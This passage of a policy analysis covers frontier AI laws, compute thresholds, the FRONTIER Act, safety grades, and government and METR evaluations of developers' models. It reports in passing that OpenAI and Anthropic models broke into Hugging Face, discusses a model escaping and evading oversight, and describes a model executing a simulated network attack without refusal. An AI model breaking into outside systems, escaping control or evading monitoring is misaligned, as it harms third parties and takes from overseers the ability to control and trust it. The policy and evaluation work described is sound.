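A law could instead impose duties on a developer once its model shows a dangerous ability, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws without help. That would target the danger more directly than thresholds based on money or compute, and it could cover both invented developers. LawAI's *Comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* recommend compute as the initial filter and call capability evaluations a particularly promising complement.

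Ball and Ramakrishnan object that if a developer's duties begin only when it finds something dangerous, it has a reason not to look. This would be a bad incentive because the public relies heavily on developers' own tests. They add that researchers still disagree about how to measure some of the abilities that matter, such as a tendency to deceive. Dangerous abilities may also appear during training, when they are hardest to measure. One purpose of regulation is to gather evidence about risk, which is difficult if the law applies only once the evidence exists.

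The incentive problem is smaller if someone other than the developer runs the tests, as the European Commission can when it considers designating a model. But testing takes skilled staff, so a state that wanted to do this would have to hire experts or pay outside ones.

A capability trigger is most useful for adding models that a cheaper test has missed. It couldn't replace California's compute test, which applies before there is a finished model to examine.

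### Lower or regularly updated compute thresholds

If the three states cut their compute threshold to 10^25 operations, they would match the EU's figure and probably cover K3. The extra burden would be small for a company with revenue of $500 million or less, because it would have only the light duties. A company with more revenue would immediately need a framework and risk assessments, even if its model was mediocre.

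The number of such companies would grow each year as chips got cheaper and budgets rose. That is a reason to raise the threshold, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it.

Regular updates would help most if the regulator could either raise or lower the threshold. LawAI suggests that legislators state the law's purpose in its text, require periodic reviews, and assign the updates to a body with enough information and expertise.

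Updates would still leave open how to count compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask, for example, whether a developer should count compute twice when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier point. If states answered such questions differently, one state's law could cover a model that another law with the same threshold did not. Developers near the threshold would also have a reason to choose the counting method that gives the lowest total.

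### California's review and OpenAI's amendments

The California Department of Technology's first annual recommendations on such changes are due by 1 January 2027. The department accepted public comments until the end of May 2026. In August, the state's register of agency reports listed no filing under the entry *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department must prefer definitions that developers can apply early and easily and that outsiders can verify. Compute fits those criteria better than the alternatives, because developers can't apply a capability test early enough, and private companies' spending and revenue are hard to verify. But the department must also consider whether the definition of "frontier model" still describes models at the frontier, and K3's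 benchmark scores are a good reason to think that it leaves out some of them.

The department must follow any federal definition that is consistent with the purposes of SB 53, so a federal threshold of 10^26 operations would make it harder for the department to recommend a lower one. Future of Privacy Forum notes that the legislature must adopt any update, so a recommendation alone would not change the definitions. If lawmakers acted in 2027, the new definitions would probably apply from 2028.

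The Carnegie report *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, says that California's early decisions, including which companies to cover, will shape how the state manages AI risks for years. It also warns that the state will have to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. That prospect makes a fixed compute threshold look even less durable, since automated researchers might find ways to train a capable model with much less compute.

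In August 2026, after its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to change SB 53 to require developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company proposed defining such incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

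These amendments would help close the gap that the break-in exposed, at little extra cost to companies that already monitor their tests. They would mainly increase supervision of developers that SB 53 already covers, rather than add new ones. Under OpenAI's definition, a model's escape might still not count as a serious incident if the model touched nobody else's confidential data.

### The FRONTIER Act

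Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act in June 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the draft would have exempted every developer with revenue of $50 million or less, so a laboratory that sold nothing would have had fewer duties under it than it has in California.

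The two representatives and four colleagues, split evenly between the parties, introduced a revised bill in July, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model above 10^26 operations | Transparency report, including risk assessments; incident reports |
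| Large frontier developer | Also had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Published framework, annual independent audit, reports on catastrophic risk, including from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Also had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Continuing assessment by a government-licensed verification organisation |

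Affiliates' money counts toward the financial tests. A developer's status can change on the first day of any month, so a laboratory that passed both tests in March would be classed as a large developer in April instead of the following January. After the Act's first year, it would then have 90 days to publish a framework. Spending on training counts even if the company records it as a long-term investment. Spending on safety evaluations also counts, although at these sums it would rarely decide a developer's tier.

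The San Francisco laboratory would be a large developer under this bill. With no sales, it would fall to the lowest tier even if it spent $10 billion, because the bill requires both revenue and spending. Legislators could fix this by deleting the $50 million revenue test.

Even developers in the lowest tier would have heavier duties than small developers have under SB 53. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), every frontier developer's transparency report would include risk assessments. The summary describes fines of up to $1 million per violation per day and doesn't limit them to large developers. A loss of control would count as a reportable incident even if no one was hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in.

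The bill would do nothing about K3 or the invented Chinese developer. It covers companies that operate in "interstate or foreign commerce", which could include a Chinese company selling to Americans, but only if the company has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Above that threshold, models with open weights are not exempt. Publishing the weights of a previously closed model can count as a substantial modification, which would require a new transparency report.

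The government could sue foreign developers more easily under a federal law than under a state law. A federal court can often consider a company's dealings with the whole country, so the government wouldn't have to show that a developer had aimed its service at California in particular. Collecting a fine from a company with no American assets would be just as hard under either law.

The Commerce Department would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, but it could only raise them. It could stop covering mediocre models as training got cheaper, but adding efficient models that fall below the thresholds would take a new act of Congress, even though the bill tells the department to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. Its emergency power to suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk would also apply only to models above the compute threshold.

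### Overriding state laws

The FRONTIER Act would also bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo audits or report incidents. Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind the clause targets. If the ban extends to developers below the federal threshold, California could no longer lower its own threshold to cover them, and the gap that K3 exposed would remain nationwide until Congress changed the law.

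Supporters of an override say that developers need one set of rules instead of rules that vary by state. A single set would help developers, but less for frontier AI than for many other subjects, because the three state laws already share most of their wording. The override does more harm if the federal rules prove too narrow, since no state could then try a broader test.

The earlier draft had a wider override, which would have suspended for three years any state law that specifically regulated the development of AI models. In *Congress Should Do Something*, a LawAI commentary, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so much state law.

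Reactions to the narrower clause were mixed. According to Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes AI auditing, called the revised bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date but asked for improvements. The consumer group Public Knowledge endorsed the bill. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objected to the override and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

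*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators had a draft in September that would have created a duty of care for AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws. Two days later, a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders to ask for safety standards set by the government instead of by companies, mandatory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed (ARI, 2026). Such a minimum would let California cover a model like K3 while Congress considered whether to follow.

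Large developers have mostly preferred a single national law. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines a June blueprint in which OpenAI proposed putting the main state requirements into federal law and then overriding state laws. Anthropic circulated its own bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October. The bill would have let the government block a model only after showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called the wording of the override "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

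In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed stricter rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. His proposals include outside testing, evaluators stationed inside laboratories, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor. Congress could impose these rules on a laboratory in San Francisco, but it couldn't put an evaluator in Moonshot's Beijing offices without China's consent. A waiting period that bound only American companies would also give their foreign rivals time to catch up.

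The FRONTIER Act doesn't appear to have become law. If it isn't enacted before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

### An international agreement

Only the Chinese government can readily make Chinese developers assess catastrophic risks, so an agreement that includes China could achieve more than another American test. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed such an agreement on 30 November 2026. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes China and the United States, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks.

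G20 members usually agree on political commitments that they carry out through their own laws. Even if China signed, DeepSeek and Moonshot would have new duties only once Chinese officials imposed them. The compact would also need to define which developers it covers, and a threshold of 10^26 operations would again leave out the leading Chinese models. Governments would also have to decide what an open-weight developer can reasonably promise, since it can't monitor every copy of its model.

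### The burden on small developers

One argument for leaving small developers out is that fixed costs take a larger share of their revenue. Suppose a framework, risk assessments and an audit together cost $3 million a year. That is 0.015% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in sales, but almost 4% for the San Francisco laboratory with $80 million. If the expense deters new companies, the few that already lead the industry keep more of its profits and more control over a powerful technology. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that regulators have limited time and expertise, and should focus on the greatest risks.

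The argument is weaker for a laboratory that already spends heavily, because the same $3 million is only 0.2% of the San Francisco laboratory's research budget.

Other requirements may burden developers more than paperwork does, however. A rule that delays a release by three months could ruin a small company that depends on one product, while a company with a dozen products could wait. Open-weight developers couldn't comply with a duty to monitor every user or withdraw a model on request, so such a rule would in effect limit frontier development to companies that sell closed models.

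Critics of regulation also suspect that the leading laboratories want rules that will hold back their rivals. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The charge has some force when a rule imposes the same fixed cost on every developer. It has much less when the rule applies only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue, as the FRONTIER Act's strictest tier does, because newcomers avoid the cost. Leading companies may gain more from having strict state laws overridden than from burdening small competitors.

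Broader rules are also harder to pass, so a bill that covered every laboratory might fail. CSIS found that the strictest state proposals failed while the more modest ones became law, and SB 53 passed after legislators narrowed it.

A cheaper change would be to let the three states fine small frontier developers that hide a critical safety incident. Small frontier developers already have to report such incidents, so those that obey the law would pay nothing extra.

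## Which developers do critics still need to watch directly?

Critics still need to watch DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, because probably no law requires them to publish a risk assessment. Critics also have good reason to keep watching Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which have the most capable models and whose legal duties are largely to keep promises they wrote themselves. Well-funded US labs with few sales seem to get the least outside scrutiny.

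### Developer by developer

The entries below are for early December 2026. A question mark means an entry is an inference or may be out of date. The second and third columns show the results of applying the laws' revenue, compute and market tests to what each company has made public.

| Developer | US state duties | EU systemic-risk duties | Signed the EU code | Within practical reach | Published safety framework | Published risk tests for latest model |
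|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full | Yes | In full | Yes | Yes | Yes? |
| Anthropic | Full | Yes | In full? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Full? | Yes | In full? | Yes | Yes | Yes? |
| Meta | Full? | Yes? | No? | Yes | Yes | Yes? |
| xAI | Full? | Yes | In part? | Yes | Yes | In part? |
| Microsoft | Full? | Yes? | In full? | Yes | Yes? | Unclear |
| Amazon | Full? | Yes? | In full? | Yes | Yes? | Unclear |
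| Mistral | Light or none? | Yes? | In full? | Yes | No | No? |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Light or none? | Unclear | No? | Yes | No? | Unclear |
| Safe Superintelligence | Light or none? | No? | No? | Yes, in the US | No? | No public model? |
| DeepSeek | None? | Yes? | No? | Barely? | No | No? |
| Alibaba | None? | Unclear | No? | Yes | No | In part? |
| Moonshot | None? | Yes? | No? | Partly? | No? | Unclear |
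| Z.ai | None? | Unclear | No? | Partly? | No? | Cyber scores |
| ByteDance | Unclear | Unclear | No? | Yes | No? | Unclear |

Most of the question marks in the second column are there because developers don't publish their training compute. Microsoft and Amazon have far more than $500 million in revenue, but the full duties apply to them only if they trained one of their own models with more than 10^26 operations. The OpenAI and Anthropic models they sell through their clouds don't count. ByteDance is the hardest to classify because it meets the revenue threshold and probably has the chips for a training run of that size, but discloses little about its best models.

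Z.ai's revenue is easier to establish because the company listed its shares in Hong Kong in January. Its revenue was $105 million in 2025 and has doubled every year since 2022, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). If revenue keeps doubling, it will first exceed $500 million in 2028, and Z.ai would become a large frontier developer in 2029 at the earliest, however big its models get before then.

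The column on the EU code relies mainly on the first list of signatories, which the European Commission published in August 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed all three chapters, which cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach. Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. The list included no major Chinese developer.

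A company that signs the safety chapter promises to send the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each systemic-risk model, but it must publish summaries only where that would help manage the risks. Mistral can therefore be a full signatory without a public framework. Meta, which has not signed, has the same legal duties as the signatories and must show in some other way that it meets them.

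### What safety grades can show

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risks, grades AI companies twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from public documents, news reports, benchmark results and a questionnaire. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies against absolute standards instead of against each other. The experts chose how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

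| Developer | Overall grade | Score (maximum 4.3) | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | D- | D |
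| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | D- |

A developer can be covered by law and still get a failing grade. xAI is probably subject to the full duties in California, and Mistral is based in the EU, but both failed. Z.ai and Alibaba are probably outside all three state laws, yet both scored higher than xAI and Mistral.

That comparison is a little unfair to the laws. The institute attributes Z.ai's and Alibaba's ratings largely to Chinese regulation. On risk assessment, the area closest to what SB 53 requires large developers to publish, both got an F while xAI got a D-. The evidence also predates the Commission's enforcement powers, which might since have improved Mistral's practices.

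The Index is better at measuring what companies disclose than what they do. The institute concedes that it can't easily tell poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume official reports are truthful. If DeepSeek ran excellent tests for biological weapons risk and kept the results secret, its grade would hardly change.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the questionnaire. xAI didn't, for the first time since the Index began. Mistral objected that the Index penalises companies for publishing weights, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The objection is fair for some indicators, such as whether a company stops people from fine-tuning away a model's safeguards, which is impossible once the weights are public. But a company that publishes weights can still test for dangerous capabilities beforehand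 and have a whistleblowing policy, so the objection can't explain F grades for risk assessment and governance.

The institute chose the nine companies partly by their April rankings on Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. The nine don't include ByteDance, Microsoft, Amazon, Thinking Machines or Moonshot, which released Kimi K3 three months later. Safe Superintelligence has no public model, so it can't appear on the leaderboard.

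### What government testers found

CAISI is part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which calls it CAISSI on its newest pages. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro by downloading the weights and running the models on its own servers, so it didn't need either company's permission.

CAISI has been tracking Chinese models for over a year. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models trailed US ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, as NIST announced. In November 2025 it found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model yet. CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the leading US models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. GLM-5.2 came out in June with overall abilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was then six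 months old.

CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2 included these scores, in percent:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: building attacks from known software flaws | 21.4 | Not tested | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF Archive Diamond: hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
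| SWE-Bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

The Chinese models nearly match the US ones on GPQA Diamond, an old public test, but are much further behind on PortBench, a private test that CAISI wrote. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2 was roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on its own uncontaminated test. Developers may have trained on the public questions, deliberately or not, so critics shouldn't rely on a company's own benchmark table to judge whether an uncovered model is dangerous.

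Kimi K3 looks weaker in government tests than on the general index where it came close to the best US models. On 23 July, four days before Moonshot published the weights, the British and American testing bodies released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. CAISI had given GLM-5.2 21.4% two weeks earlier, so a difference of a few points means little. K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, which is the most serious kind of exploit. The best models did so in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

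The testers also had K3 attack a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models, but it completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if somebody directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulated network had no defenders, so a real one should be harder to attack.

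The safeguards did little to stop such attacks. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit. K3 didn't refuse to build exploits or carry out attacks either. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did. If anything, these results overstate how well the safeguards work, because anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away.

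None of this shows which dangers the developers tested for themselves, and Z.ai reported no cyber or safeguard results for GLM-5.2. The published government results for GLM-5.2 and K3 also include no test of whether the model deceives its developer or evades oversight, a danger the state laws describe.

A government also has an obvious conflict of interest when it grades a rival country's products. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, welcomed the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation as clear evidence that "American AI dominates". But CAISI publishes its methods, and others can download the same weights and repeat the public tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also reached a similar result in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which put GLM-5.2 level with Claude Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks. CAISI had found the two models level on cyber capabilities overall.

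### Should attention move to developers that needn't disclose?

Critics may add more by moving their attention to developers that get less scrutiny. Anthropic's August risk report is 186 pages long, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and developers' safety claims, has already published reviews of two of its sections. Another critic may find something new in the report, but many capable people are already reading it. Moonshot and DeepSeek publish far less about catastrophic risk, and fewer people seem to be pressing them to publish more. They also release their models' weights, so they can't undo a mistake by withdrawing a model.

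Z.ai's recent record is the best evidence that such attention could work. It released GLM-5.2's weights in June without reporting any cyber results, and CAISI published its own results in July. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks of testing because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). It also limited the most sensitive functions to verified users. Baptista and Chen quote an observer who believed that no Chinese laboratory had publicly delayed releasing weights on safety grounds before.

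Z.ai also published GLM-5.3's score on ExploitBench, the test CAISI had used on its predecessor. The timing suggests that outside testing influenced the company, but Z.ai may instead have copied Anthropic's limited release of Mythos that spring. The precaution lasted only two weeks. Z.ai then released the weights under the permissive MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register to use their most capable hacking models.

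Some people want to keep attention on the laboratories the laws cover because their models are more capable. US models were months ahead in the government tests, so new dangers will probably appear first at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models also caused the break-ins of summer 2026, when both companies were subject to California's full duties.

They also argue that holding a company to its own promises does little if the company can weaken them. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger limits. Public criticism may therefore be the main deterrent to weakening a promise.

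Anthropic, for example, has a long-standing voluntary policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and a separate "frontier compliance framework" for its legal obligations. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin called the compliance framework weaker and complained that it has no binding provisions on internal deployment, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a blogger's account of the exchange (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei defended having both documents, saying the company needs flexibility. That may be true, but a company that wants flexibility will put its firmest commitments in its voluntary policy, which no attorney general can enforce.

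### METR's reviews of Anthropic

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) for METR, tested one of Anthropic's central claims. The claim was that, as of July, Anthropic's models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm because of misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that their developer didn't intend.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If the reviewers are right, there will be less reason for reassurance as the models become more capable.

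Jurkovic and colleagues' finding about monitoring matters most for critics who depend on public documents. After reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they judged its monitoring to be weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who had carefully read all 186 public pages would have had too favorable an impression of it. The reviewers themselves could rely only on the internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but did neither.

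METR got much more access for its next two publications, on AI models that speed up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself.

Outsiders can't easily settle that disagreement. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a legitimate concern, but the redactions prevent the public from checking whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold it set for itself.

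METR's reviews can only partly replace wider scrutiny. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, isn't independent enough, and has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that the shared research centre where it works hosts some of those employees. Its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on information from Anthropic, which could also edit the text (METR, 2026).

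METR has published unflattering conclusions despite those ties. In a May review, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk from automated research. Gyges is still right that a reviewer who works by invitation can't do a regulator's job.

Anthropic also discloses things that a company with fewer duties and weaker habits of publishing would probably never reveal. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is, the company raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" and admitted to an eleven-month gap in one of the classifiers it uses to screen for dangerous requests. DeepSeek could have had a worse failure without anyone outside knowing. Critics who count published failures will therefore be hardest on the companies that publish most.

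### The Center for AI Safety's statement

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signatories accuse Anthropic of quietly weakening its safety pledges, lobbying for self-serving regulation, and racing to build self-improving AI even as it warns that such AI could escape human control. They single out Anthropic because it "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company" and benefits commercially and politically from that reputation.

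The statement drew over 1,000 signatures within a week, according to the center's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Signers included Nobel and Turing laureates, Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf and the accelerationist Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). Anthropic went public the next day anyway and raised more than $81 billion, the largest share offering ever.

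The statement is weak evidence about where risk lies. It offers no new tests, and its introduction acknowledges that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race. A few signatories have competing interests. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, and Wolf's company distributes open-weight models that compete with Anthropic's. Most of the listed signatories have no obvious competing interest, and the validity of their complaint that Anthropic's conduct doesn't match its warnings doesn't depend on who makes it.

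Several people behind the Future of Life Institute's Index also signed, including the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, its president, Anthony Aguirre, and one of the Index's seven graders, David Krueger. Signing is consistent with the Index ranking Anthropic first, because the top grade, a C+, can still be too low for a company building something this dangerous. Mowshowitz takes a similar view of Anthropic, as possibly "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment".

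Both sides of the dispute are mostly right. Uncovered developers get too little scrutiny for how capable their models are, and covered developers still need as much as before, because METR's reviews show that even long public reports can mislead. If critics moved all their attention to China, they would be trusting Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to set their own standards while their models become more dangerous.

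### Can criticism reach a company with no Western customers or staff?

Criticism usually changes a company through people it needs, such as customers, investors, employees and governments. Anthropic needs all of them, so it responds to criticism. In October, Amodei answered Calvin's criticisms publicly and at length, accepted that some of the examples Calvin gave were mistakes, and wrote that a company of Anthropic's size should face harsh criticism almost every day.

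Employees matter because AI companies compete fiercely for them. A researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September wrote that neither it nor OpenAI "is acting responsibly", Fortune (2026) reported. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, nearly all of them at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta, signed a public letter about slowing the pace of AI development.

Western critics can put very little pressure on DeepSeek. Its owner also runs a hedge fund, so the company depends less on outside investors, and many of its foreign users download its models for free. It didn't answer the Future of Life Institute's questionnaire. It has made changes for regulators who could restrict its service, which critics can't do.

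Z.ai is much easier to influence. It has public shareholders, was worth about $65 billion in July, and plans a second listing in Shanghai. It answered the questionnaire, and its announcement of GLM-5.3 echoed the language of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's limited-access scheme for Mythos. xAI ignored the same questionnaire, so nationality is a poor guide to which developers can be influenced.

Suppose a developer has no Western customers, staff or investors at all. An open letter from Berkeley probably won't change its next release. Critics would do better to work through others:

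- **Companies that use or host its models.** Airbnb, or a cloud provider selling access to K3, could ask for test results before adopting the next version. A developer that wants large customers would have a reason to provide them.
- **Chinese researchers and institutions.** Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, was one of the Index's graders. Chinese officials may listen to him about missing safety frameworks when they would dismiss an American.
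- **The developer's home regulators.** They could ask about biological weapons before they let a chatbot launch.

American officials make all three routes harder when they mix safety with trade rivalry. Lutnick welcomed the DeepSeek evaluation by saying it showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". A Chinese company can easily dismiss a safety finding that officials use to promote its competitors.

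### Watching a developer without criticising it

Critics can find out what a developer and its models can do by testing each release, saving copies of safety documents before they change, and noting what the company has stopped reporting. This work is useful even if the developer never replies. AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to act before today's hacking abilities become available without the same safeguards. GLM-5.2 matched the cyber capabilities of a closed model released four months earlier, so a bank that started fixing its software in February had about four months before anyone could download a model with those capabilities.

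Public criticism is meant to change what a developer does, so it is worth the effort only if someone with influence over the developer might listen. It can also do harm. If testers report that a particular open-weight model never refuses to build exploits, defenders get a useful warning, but criminals also learn which model to download. Testers who find something worse than what the public already knows could tell the developer and governments first, and publish the details later or not at all.

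Testing models and reading risk reports require different people. Testing K3 takes security engineers and expensive chips, while anyone with patience and some knowledge of the subject can read Anthropic's risk report. A policy analyst who switched from Anthropic to Moonshot would soon run out of documents to read. A team of testers could study K3 for a year, whereas METR had ten business days of access to test Mythos 5.1.

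The most neglected developers may be Thinking Machines in San Francisco and Safe Superintelligence in Palo Alto. The Future of Life Institute hasn't graded either company, and the recent model evaluations on NIST's list are all of Chinese models. Outsiders can test Thinking Machines' open-weight model, Inkling, but they can only ask Safe Superintelligence questions because it offers them nothing to test.

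Both companies should be sensitive to public criticism, because they depend on investors and on researchers who could easily work elsewhere. Thinking Machines' chief scientist, John Schulman, signed the July letter. Critics could ask each company whether it has begun a training run above 10^26 operations, what result would make it stop a run, and who at the company could order that. SB 53 doesn't require companies with so little revenue to answer these questions, but an investor could insist on written answers before funding the next run.
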